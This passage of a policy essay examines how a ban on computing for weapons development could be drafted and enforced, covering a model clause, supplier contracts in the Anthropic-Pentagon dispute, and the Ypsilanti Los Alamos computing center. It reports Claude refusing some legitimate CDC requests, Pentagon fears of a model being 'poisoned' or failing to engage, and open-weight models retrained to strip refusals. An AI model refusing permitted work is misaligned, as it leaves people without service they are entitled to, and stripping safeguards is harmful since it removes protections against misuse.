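A customer test depends on who is using the machines. EuroHPC JU manages the EU's shared supercomputers, and its *Access to EuroHPC Systems* explains that it allocates time to European scientific, industrial and public-sector users. A ban could use the same kind of test to exclude defense ministries and arms companies. A cloud provider could apply such a rule when a customer signs up, without looking at any data.

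A rule that applied only to military customers would cover too much, because it would include an army hospital that trains software to read X-rays. It would also miss a university working under a defense contract, or a start-up that sells drones for surveying crops and later adds an explosive charge. Civilian institutions may also take on military purposes. A 2025 proposal on EU Monitor would add "security use needs" to the purposes that European supercomputing technology serves. The European Parliament (2025) described using EU funding programs for dual-use and defense technology as a step towards military readiness.

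A ban can also use the purpose of the computing to narrow a broad definition, as the export section of Sanders's bill does. The section defines hardware to include every product that contains an integrated circuit, which would cover a washing machine. But the bill would prohibit an export only if the hardware was for an AI data center, or for training or deploying AI models at scale, in a country without comparable laws.

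In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI rules for ten years. It defined an AI system as any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that operates even partly using AI. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability* argues that this wording could cover almost anything and would have invited lawsuits. The Senate removed the provision before the bill became law. A weapons ban that used the same definition without a purpose test would have the same problem.

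Of these tests, only purpose separates a program for finding tanks from one for counting traffic. But purpose is hard to verify, because customers can lie about it or change it later.

A drafter should therefore define what is illegal by the purpose of the computing, and can use the facility or the amount of computing to determine who must keep records. The customer's identity can help a supplier decide whom to question.

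### Which work counts as weapons development

A ban on every military use of AI would not need to define weapons development. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) opposes all such uses and considers prohibition the only responsible path. That position is consistent, but a law based on it would treat an army's use of AI for payroll the same as its use of AI for targeting.

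SIPRI (2025) distinguishes AI in weapons from AI for decision support, intelligence analysis and target recommendation, and from AI in communication platforms. Only the first clearly involves developing a weapon. The table applies the approach that the arguments for a ban best support, restricting computing only for weapons that the law prohibits. Its example of such a weapon is an autonomous drone that targets people.

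| Work | Covered? | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | No | Covered once researchers adapt the results to the drone |
| Design and simulation | Yes | Applies even if nobody ever builds the drone |
| Training of targeting software | Yes | Depends on what the software does after it recognizes a person |
| Intelligence analysis | No | Covered if engineers connect the software to the drone so that it chooses the targets |
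| Logistics | No | Ordering fuel is not development; designing the drone's launcher is |
| Maintenance of existing weapons | No | Covered if an update lets a lawful drone target people |
| Defense against missiles | No | Covered if engineers adapt the software to attack people |
| Safety testing | Partly | Allowed for lawful weapons, and for protection against the drone |

For basic research, a drafter can borrow the definition in the Pentagon's budget rules, which is study without specific applications in mind. This is also a test of purpose, and researchers have a reason to mention applications because funders like to hear about them. The ban should cover a grant proposal to develop a seeker for a particular drone, but not one to improve recognition of pedestrians "for many uses."

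Excluding intelligence analysis is the most uncomfortable decision. Software that proposes targets to an officer may contribute to more deaths than any autonomous weapon now in service. But the danger comes mainly from how staff use it against particular people, and the same program that finds a missile launcher can find earthquake survivors. Article 36 has proposed separate rules for AI-driven targeting that would prevent AI systems from becoming the primary basis for life-and-death decisions and require states to be transparent about the targeting functions they use. Such rules suit the problem better than a ban on computing, but the exclusion leaves a large gap until states adopt them.

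Maintaining a lawful weapon is a simple case, since a howitzer crew needs spare parts regardless of the law on autonomous drones. The case is much harder if a government wants to freeze an arsenal without giving it up, because keeping old weapons reliable can look very similar to improving them. This is why residents and officials in Michigan can dispute whether "stewardship" of nuclear weapons counts as weapons work.

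Safety testing raises a similar difficulty. A simulation might show that a drone mistakes farm workers for soldiers. The makers of a lawful drone should find and correct this fault, but correcting it in a prohibited drone also completes the weapon. The exemption should therefore cover only tests for protection, inspection or dismantling.

### The general-purpose criterion

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced the dual-use problem decades earlier. Thiodiglycol is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Banning it would close ink factories, but banning only finished mustard gas would let an army stockpile the ingredients.

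The convention solves this with what lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. Article II treats every toxic chemical, and every precursor used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless two conditions hold. The holder must intend it for a purpose that the convention permits, and the types and quantities must be consistent with that purpose. The permitted purposes are:

- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful activities;
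- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare; and
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

An army may thus keep highly toxic rocket fuel, because it intends to burn the fuel, not poison anyone with it. The convention also lists chemicals to organize declarations and inspections, but these lists do not limit the ban. Chlorine is on none of them, yet a bomb filled with chlorine to choke people is still a chemical weapon. The ban also covers a newly invented poison as soon as somebody makes it as a weapon.

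A drafter could prohibit computing for certain purposes without naming chips. This would be a great advantage, because chips and models change faster than treaties do.

The main obstacle is that the convention outlaws a whole method of warfare, whereas states regard most weapons as lawful. If a computing ban covered all weapons and permitted only peaceful and protective purposes, a state that joined could no longer use covered computers to design an artillery shell. Most states with arms industries would reject this and ask for a further exemption for lawful weapons, which would cover nearly all the work the ban was meant to stop.

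The criterion works much better when applied to a list of prohibited weapons. It would then permit any military purpose unconnected with a listed weapon, which closely follows the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state could still design artillery shells and would lose only what it had already agreed to give up.

Weapons work is harder to detect from the amount of computing a company uses than from the amount of a chemical it holds. Inspectors can compare an ink factory's stock of thiodiglycol with its sales of ink. But a company that trains software for traffic cameras might use a million times more computing than a drone that targets people requires, so the weapons work would not stand out from the ordinary variation in its computing bills. The company can also copy the finished software without using up anything an inspector could count. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) makes a similar point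 in comparing AI with nuclear weapons, and considers it far harder to distinguish civilian from military uses of AI than to govern physical items.

Intent is also more complicated for computing than for chemicals. A company that stores chemicals often decides what to do with them, but in a cloud data center, one company owns the chips and another decides what they calculate. A rule on computing must therefore specify whose intent matters.

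The Biological Weapons Convention also uses a purpose test, permitting protective and peaceful work, but it has no inspection body. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and continued a large secret weapons program, which Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The general-purpose criterion can define forbidden computing well, but someone still has to check what people are using computing for.

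### A model clause

The following clause combines these elements. A legislature would adopt it alongside a ban on the weapons themselves. An annex would name the prohibited weapons, which might include autonomous weapons that target people directly and those that can change their own target profile after activation.

1. No person may use covered computing to develop a prohibited weapon, or supply covered computing to another person for that purpose.
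2. To develop a weapon means to design, simulate or modify it, or to create or train software or components specifically for it.
3. Covered computing means a data center that can draw more than 20 megawatts, counting together any sites that one operator links for the same task; any service that rents out AI chips, whatever its size; and AI chips sold for use in either.
4. A supplier violates paragraph 1 if it knows the customer's purpose, or if it has information that would lead a reasonable supplier to inquire and it fails to do so.
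5. A person may use covered computing to protect people against a prohibited weapon, to inspect or dismantle one, or to determine whether a weapon is prohibited. The person must register the work beforehand, and the type and amount of computing must be consistent with the stated purpose.
6. In a shared facility, these rules apply only to the prohibited work. The operator must stop that work and preserve its records, and may continue to serve other customers.

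The word "specifically" in paragraph 2 protects the makers of general tools. Without it, a company that sells a programming language or a weather model could be treated as developing every weapon whose engineers use its product. Manufacturers could try to exploit the word by labeling a weapon's software as general, so courts should look at contracts, specifications and test plans as well as the label.

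Paragraph 4 does not require a provider to search private files, but the provider must inquire if a customer's request for technical help mentions a seeker that homes in on people. This standard is a compromise. Providers liable only for what they actually knew would have a reason never to ask, while those liable for every violation might read all their customers' data or refuse any customer connected with defense, including the army hospital.

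The exemptions in paragraph 5 are deliberately narrow and will probably cause the hardest bargaining. Maine's moratorium failed over an exemption. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, citing its effect on a $550 million redevelopment project in the town of Jay, according to McGuireWoods. A legislature considering a weapons clause should expect particular laboratories and companies to request exemptions, and should decide early which it can accept.

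Paragraph 6 requires the operator to be able to separate customers from one another, which commercial cloud providers normally do anyway to protect data. Without this requirement, one customer's violation could close a building that also serves banks and hospitals.

The clause leaves some gaps. An arms company could build its own five-megawatt data center and stay below the threshold, or train a small model on a workstation. Lowering the threshold would cover the data center but not the workstation. The ban on the weapons themselves should therefore also prohibit developing them on any computer, so that the company would be breaking the law in either case.

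### The clause applied to four users

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California uses its El Capitan supercomputer to simulate how nuclear warheads would explode. El Capitan needs about 30 megawatts and has liquid cooling, so it would fit the Sanders definition of an AI data center even if nobody ever ran an AI model on it. A test based on AI training would exclude the warhead simulations, while a test based on who the customer is would include them but also cover the laboratory's climate research.

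Under the model clause, whether nuclear weapons simulations are banned depends on which weapons a state lists in the annex. The United States would not list nuclear weapons, so the simulations would remain legal there. A party to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons could list them, and its laboratories would have no dispute over stewardship, because that treaty bans possessing the weapons as well as developing them. The clause would be difficult to apply to a state that keeps its warheads but promises not to design new ones, because the same software can estimate how an old warhead is aging and how a new one would perform. To tell these uses apart, inspectors would have to examine the designs that scientists enter into the software, which are among a government's most closely guarded secrets. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, which has never entered into force, avoids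 this problem by prohibiting explosions but not simulations.

A drone maker rents cloud chips for a weekend to train recognition software. The rental service is covered computing whatever its size, so whether the work is legal depends on the drone. The work is legal if the drone attacks only tanks and cannot change its own target profile, but the drone maker violates paragraph 1 if the drone attacks people. The training images would not show which drone is being built, since both need pictures of people. The cloud provider probably violates nothing, unless it has seen something that should have made it inquire. A broader annex that listed every armed drone would make the provider's task easier, because the provider could refuse the whole industry, but it would also forbid weapons that most states consider lawful.

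An army might use a general chatbot to write leave requests. The chatbot's developer probably trained it in a facility that meets the facility test and with enough computing to meet an amount test, and its customer is a military. Three of the four tests would therefore restrict this use. The purpose test would not, and the use is legal under the model clause. Summarizing invoices for a prohibited drone would also be legal, because it does not involve designing, simulating or modifying the weapon. An engineer who had the chatbot write the code that selects people as targets would violate the clause, and the supplier would share the liability only if paragraph 4 applied.

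The last user is a university group that trains and publishes a program that detects pedestrians, to make road crossings safer. Two years later, an arms company copies the file and adapts it for a drone that attacks people. The university did nothing wrong, because it didn't build the program specifically for a weapon or know of the company's plan. Holding it responsible would discourage researchers from publishing almost any work on computer vision. If the group later accepts money to improve the version used in the drone, it becomes a developer from then on.

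The arms company violates the clause if it adapts the program on rented chips. But adapting a finished model takes much less computing than training one, so the company may need only a workstation, and then only the ban on the weapon applies. This gap is the clause's weakest point, and no definition of a data center would close it.

The law should also judge each use of the program separately, rather than fix the program's status when someone creates it. Software also moves from military to civilian use. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* describes how European defense companies develop AI under the Act's military exemption, and raises the question of who decides where civilian technology ends and military use begins. Under the model clause, whoever puts the software to a new use makes that decision first and is responsible for it.

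## Enforcement through suppliers' contracts

No legislature has adopted anything like the model clause, but a company that sells AI models or rents out chips can write a similar restriction into its contracts. The restriction binds only the customers who sign, and the company usually has to discover violations itself.

### What suppliers can restrict and detect

Most suppliers publish a usage policy that customers must accept, though a customer as large as an army often negotiates its own version. If a customer breaks the terms, the supplier can end the service or go to court, but the terms do not physically prevent misuse. Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so people injured by a weapon could not rely on the supplier's terms.

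A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests. This works even where the developer cannot monitor how the model is used, but the model can respond only to what a request reveals. It may refuse to write code that makes a drone dive on people, but it will probably write code that keeps a camera centered on a pedestrian, even if both are for the same drone. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic and its partners then worked to fix the problem.

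Monitoring software can score requests for risk as they arrive and block the riskiest. A supplier that runs the model on its own machines can also suspend the customer within minutes.

Much of this is unavailable on government networks. The Pentagon used special models called Claude Gov, which came with software that recorded risk scores but could not intervene. Anthropic could not see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change or shut off a model after delivering it. Judge Rita Lin therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

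| Measure | Supplier's own cloud | Government network, as with Claude Gov | Customer's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Logs may reveal a violation | The supplier depends on the customer, leaks or the press | The supplier depends on the customer, leaks or the press |
| Trained refusals | Stop requests that reveal a forbidden purpose | Stop requests that reveal a forbidden purpose | Work until the customer retrains the model |
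| Monitoring | Can alert staff and block requests | Records scores that the supplier cannot see | None, unless the customer agrees to it |
| Suspension | Immediate | The supplier can only withhold the next version | The supplier can only withhold updates and support |

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

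In the fall of 2025, during talks on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum then made "any lawful use" a standard term for AI contracts.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally purchased data into a full picture of any American's life, and that the law had not caught up. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was more limited. He thought they might prove critical to national defense, but that current models were not reliable enough to power them and proper safeguards did not exist.

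Anthropic was not refusing to help develop weapons. Amodei had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make autonomous weapons more reliable, which a ban on AI computing for weapons development might forbid. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, claimed the opposite on CNBC in November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He may have meant Anthropic's commercial terms, which were stricter than the Pentagon's and may have applied to military contractors. Lin's account of the Pentagon's policy supports RedState's report, since it identifies only the two disputed restrictions as constant.

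The Pentagon's main worry was that a supplier might interfere with military operations. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders, at a meeting in December 2025, expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState, drawing on press reports that Anthropic gave the court, identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

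The better argument against the restrictions is that an officer facing an attack cannot wait for a company's lawyers, so an exception that requires a phone call may be useless in an emergency. But the Pentagon could have avoided this problem by using another supplier's model for the two prohibited purposes, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said he would otherwise designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was dangerous and the second implied it was essential.

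Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal letter that arrived on March 4 was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Anthropic a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

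### The court rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The statute in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed it lacked the access to do that, the Pentagon argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned". Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing them in public. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic, though she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

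The second case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets agencies exclude risky technology from their systems. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The act covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The judges also rejected the retaliation claim because they thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential.

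MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

The two courts also differed on whether Anthropic could enforce the Pentagon's usage policy. Lin found that it had no technical means of doing so, while the appeals court majority described it as "willing and able" to do so through training. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic cannot alter a model it has delivered but can train the next one differently.

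Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but they do not let it ban all dealings between contractors and Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. No decision on the request had become public by early December.

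If the appeals ruling stands, trained refusals will be the riskiest restriction for an American military supplier, even though they are the only restriction that works without seeing the customer's data. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the court's reasoning could also apply, for example, to a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defense bill pending in Congress would prohibit the government from designating American companies as supply chain risks for declining contract terms.

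### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order against Anthropic and soon published some of the contract's wording. In the table, Anthropic's position comes from Amodei's statement and Lin's ruling.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most military uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes |
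| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
| Other important decisions | No separate rule besides the one on surveillance | The model may not take over high-stakes decisions if the same rules require a person's approval |
| Testing | Current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons | Weapons that use AI must undergo the testing in Directive 3000.09 |
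| Where the model runs | On partners' government platforms, where Anthropic cannot see prompts | Only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safety software and security-cleared staff |

Because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, the words after "where" in OpenAI's clause would probably allow its model to help direct a drone that hunts tanks in radio silence, if senior officials had approved the drone. Anthropic's restriction would not allow its model to be used this way.

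Anthropic's wording has a gap too. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". A drone that selects its own targets while an operator watches is an autonomous weapon system under all three main definitions, but Anthropic might have considered it only partly autonomous.

The Pentagon can also rewrite its policies. OpenAI maintains that its contract fixes the rules on autonomous weapons as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the contract's limits. The testing clause cites the directive by its 2023 date, but the clause on human control refers to law and policy without a date, so the Pentagon could argue that it means whatever policy is in force.

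OpenAI relies more on its technical safeguards. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. A drone under heavy jamming would need one, but a model in a data center could still choose targets for weapons that keep a radio link. OpenAI accepted a weaker restriction, but if its staff can see how the Pentagon uses the model, they may detect violations that Anthropic would have missed and so be better able to enforce the restriction.

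In an internal message that reached the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safety measures "safety theater". He later apologized for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

### Google and xAI

Google once had a stricter rule than either company. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, it promised not to build AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. It removed the promise from its AI principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, argued that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law but did not rule out any type of weapon.

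Google did not need anyone's consent to make this change. Abandoning a public pledge can embarrass a company, but outsiders have no contract to enforce.

In April 2026 The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for any lawful government purpose. The reported text states that the models are not intended for, and should not be used for, autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also states that Google has no right to veto lawful military decisions. The difference between "shall" and "should", which the Geneva delegates disputed, matters here because a customer that ignores a "should" may not have violated the contract.

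Elon Musk's company xAI appears to have asked for fewer restrictions. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had accepted the all-lawful-use standard for classified systems. If the contract contains no further limits, only the law and the Pentagon's own policies restrict the use of xAI's models under it.

### Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence

Microsoft cut off a military customer, the Israeli intelligence unit known as Unit 8200, in September 2025 after journalists revealed how the unit was using its Azure cloud. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on August 6 that the unit was storing a vast quantity of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Azure, much of it in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit told the journalists that officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

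Microsoft had already reviewed its work with the Israeli military that spring. In May it said it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people, but acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. It opened a second review after the August reports. Its president, Brad Smith, said the reviewers relied on Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements and internal messages, and did not read the customer's stored data. Those records supported parts of the reporting, including the use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

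On September 25 Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, citing its rule against mass surveillance of civilians. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military and continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

The suspension came seven weeks after the press reports. By then, according to The Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data center and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft enforced its terms, but there is little reason to think the surveillance stopped. Training software for a small drone over a weekend would also be much harder to notice than this huge archive, which left traces in Microsoft's accounts.

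### Should private companies set military policy?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that a critical supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Thayer works at a think tank aligned with President Trump and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, but people who don't share his politics can still share his concern. Voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president. In 2022 Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his company's Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. That decision also left a military operation dependent on one businessman's judgment, and people who welcome Anthropic's restrictions may be less comfortable with it.

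Supporters of such restrictions reply that companies may choose what they sell. Amodei accepted that the military, not Anthropic, makes military decisions, and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. If both sides know about a restriction when they sign, the military can make other plans, which it could not do if a company switched off a service in the middle of a battle.

This distinction answers most of the objection. A supplier should state its limits before the sale, apply them to kinds of use instead of individual missions, and give notice before it withdraws. The government can then buy elsewhere. The government goes too far if it also punishes the supplier's unrelated business, because that turns the supplier's choice about whether to sell into an order. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic makes a similar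 argument in its rehearing request.

A company's freedom to refuse does not make it a good substitute for a legislature, however. Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons partly because of its own view of their reliability, and it could drop the objection when its models improve.

### When the customer can go elsewhere

A supplier's refusal prevents a use only if the customer has no adequate alternative. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI's agreement supported his claim. If five companies could do a job and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would accept would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. In reality, their decisions affect one another. One company's refusal may encourage others to refuse too, but the punishment of Anthropic gives them a reason to agree.

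Anthropic could afford to refuse. It told Lin's court that the Pentagon's measures might cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but Freedom Bunker reports that the company went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A start-up with one large military customer might not survive the same measures.

Open-weight models weaken contracts further. Their developers publish the file that contains the finished model, so anyone can download it, run it privately and retrain it to remove refusals. The license may forbid military use, but the developer can't cut off a user who violates it. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes, although Meta's license banned such use. Meta called the use unauthorized but could not reverse it. The same month, Meta changed its policy to let American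 defense agencies and their contractors use Llama.

Contracts can still delay a use that a supplier forbids, because replacing the supplier takes time. The Pentagon's 180-day schedule for removing Claude suggests this, and the Pentagon used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. The delay can be valuable if a customer needs the most capable model and few companies have one. It does little to stop developers of small drones, who may not need a supplier.

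Refusals can also make a hidden disagreement public. Before the dispute, few people outside the Pentagon knew what its AI contracts allowed. Some of the bills now before Congress are a response to the dispute.

A legal ban would make suppliers' contracts far more useful. If a statute prohibited autonomous weapons that target people, a contract for "any lawful use" would no longer allow a model to control one, whether the supplier was OpenAI, Google or xAI. No company would lose that business to a less scrupulous competitor bound by the same law. But a supplier that cannot read its customer's prompts still could not tell whether the customer was obeying the statute, so the model clause's duty to inquire would rarely apply.

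## Enforcement through permits, export licenses and customer checks

Even if suppliers don't write restrictions into their contracts, governments can refuse permission to build a data center, require a license to export its chips, or make cloud companies check their customers. None of these powers was created to stop a government's own weapons work, which limits how well they could enforce the model clause.

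### Permission to build

A developer who wants to build a data center usually needs land zoned for that use, local approval of the site plan, and connections to water, sewers and electricity. State officials may also review the effects on wetlands and stormwater. Refusing any of these approvals or connections can stop a project before anyone installs a chip, and officials don't need access to secret work to refuse. But the approvals concern the building, so officials can limit its noise or water use but generally have no authority over what its computers calculate.

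Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, has tried to use this power against a weapons laboratory. The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, plan to build a $1.25 billion computing center in the township. At a town hall in September 2026, the project's leader, Steven Ceccio, confirmed that Los Alamos would get 90% of the facility, according to Truthout. The university would use the other 10% for unclassified research. The center would draw about 50 megawatts when it opens and eventually 100, five times the threshold in the model clause.

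### What the center would do for nuclear weapons

In a July letter to Congresswoman Debbie Dingell, Grasso (2026), the university's president, and Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, wrote that nobody would produce or store nuclear weapons at the center or bring nuclear materials there. They acknowledged that Los Alamos's research there could serve its mission to provide the military with nuclear deterrence options. In The University Record's *A closer look at Los Alamos, U-M research facility*, Ceccio described the defense work as stewardship, meaning simulations that keep the existing stockpile safe and reliable without nuclear tests.

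Officials have confirmed that the University of Michigan's proposed computing center will support the production at other sites of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons (Michigan Public, *University of Michigan chooses site for controversial "computing center" near Ypsilanti*). For *U-M's proposed computing center draws concerns over role in nuclear weapons modernization*, Epperson (2026) interviewed two physicists who see a clear difference between maintaining old warheads and designing new ones, and worry that the stewardship program now does both. Ceccio told her that these activities form "a continuum".

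The denials are therefore accurate but incomplete. Nobody would assemble a warhead in Ypsilanti, but simulating a new warhead there would count as development under the model clause if a state had listed nuclear weapons.

It is unclear how much of the computing would go to weapons. Jay Coghlan, director of the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, told MacGregor that core nuclear weapons programs receive $6 billion of the laboratory's $7 billion annual budget, or 86% (*Nuclear Watch New Mexico warns Ypsi Township computing center will feed nuclear arms race*). If Los Alamos divided its computing the same way, weapons would take about 77% of the whole center. But budgets also pay for plutonium handling and construction, which need little computing, so this estimate is rough at best.

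### The township's moratoria

In August 2025 the township's trustees passed a resolution calling on the university and Los Alamos to move the project to another site, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan utility OKs 12-month ban on supplying water for data centers* (2026). On October 21 the council of the neighboring city of Ypsilanti passed its own resolution against the center, according to Meerschaert's *Ypsilanti City Council votes to oppose U-M/Los Alamos Facility* (2025). The trustees went further on March 31, 2026, when they unanimously passed a resolution opposing a Los Alamos nuclear research facility anywhere in the township. None of these resolutions could stop the project, because Michigan's constitution gives public universities a degree of autonomy and they do not have to follow local zoning rules.

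The township then asked the local water utility to suspend new water and sewer service to data centers and AI computing facilities, and on April 22 the utility voted to do so for 12 months, according to Ypsilanti Township's *Data Center Information*. During that time the utility will not promise service or reserve capacity, even conditionally (The Sun Times News, 2026). The stated purpose is to study water supply, wastewater, customers' rates and environmental effects.

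The day before the vote, the university threatened legal action. According to 404 Media's *University Claims Withholding Water From Nuclear Weapons Data Center Is 'Unlawfully Discriminatory'*, the university argued that a utility may suspend service only for genuine utility reasons, such as a documented shortage, and that this utility had singled out data centers by name. The utility's director replied that he believed the moratorium was lawful.

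On August 18, a week after the university chose its site, the trustees unanimously adopted a 180-day moratorium on major electrical infrastructure, such as the substation that the power company DTE plans to build for the center. 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium* calls it a delaying tactic. The target was well chosen, because the university is exempt from zoning but DTE may not be.

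The university's regents approved the project anyway on November 19, by seven votes to one. *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* (Giella, 2026) reports that they authorized $785 million in construction costs. WEMU's *U-M Board of Regents votes to proceed with Ypsi Township research computing center* (2026) puts the cost of the first phase at $450 million. The dissenting regent, Paul Brown, wanted the project built elsewhere, in a community that consented to it.

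Construction should begin in late 2027, and the center should open in 2031. Counting from the dates of the votes, the electrical moratorium ends in February 2027 and the water moratorium in April. Unless officials extend them, both will expire months before construction begins. They may still delay the design work, which depends on firm commitments of water and power.

### What the township can still try

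The township's attorney, Doug Winters, has authority to pursue "all legal means" against the center, according to Michigan Public's *U-M Regents approve "research computing center" in Ypsilanti Township* (2026). Governor-elect Jocelyn Benson has said she supports a one-year moratorium on new data centers in the state. A moratorium that exempted university research would not help the township.

WEMU's *Ypsilanti Township vows to continue fight over U-M/Los Alamos computing center* reports that the township could also try to force a study of whether the site contains an Indigenous burial ground, or challenge the zoning exemption because 90% of the project is for Los Alamos. The challenge makes sense, since the exemption exists to protect universities. But if Winters persuades a court that the center really belongs to Los Alamos, the federal government could claim its own constitutional protection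 from local regulation. In 1990, a federal judge struck down an Oakland, California, ordinance that had banned nuclear weapons work in the city.

Michigan House Democrats introduced a bill in June to end the universities' exemption. Because the exemption comes from the state constitution, the university could challenge that law too if it passes.

Funding decisions may limit the project more effectively than zoning. The state has allocated $100 million to the project, but Los Alamos has committed no funds. A laboratory spokesperson told Truthout that the classified center does not appear in the planned future budgets of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratory. If Congress never paid for the computers, the laboratory's share of the building would stay empty.

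### Objections to weapons and objections to the building

Opponents of the center do not all oppose it for the same reason. Some object to nuclear weapons. Nathan Kim, a doctoral student who organizes for the graduate employees' union, told Epperson that the center "should not be built anywhere". Cory Lakatos, a Catholic father of four who lives near the site, told Truthout that he would not want to live beside nuclear weapons research even if it caused no pollution or noise.

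Other objections would apply equally to a data center that did only cancer research:

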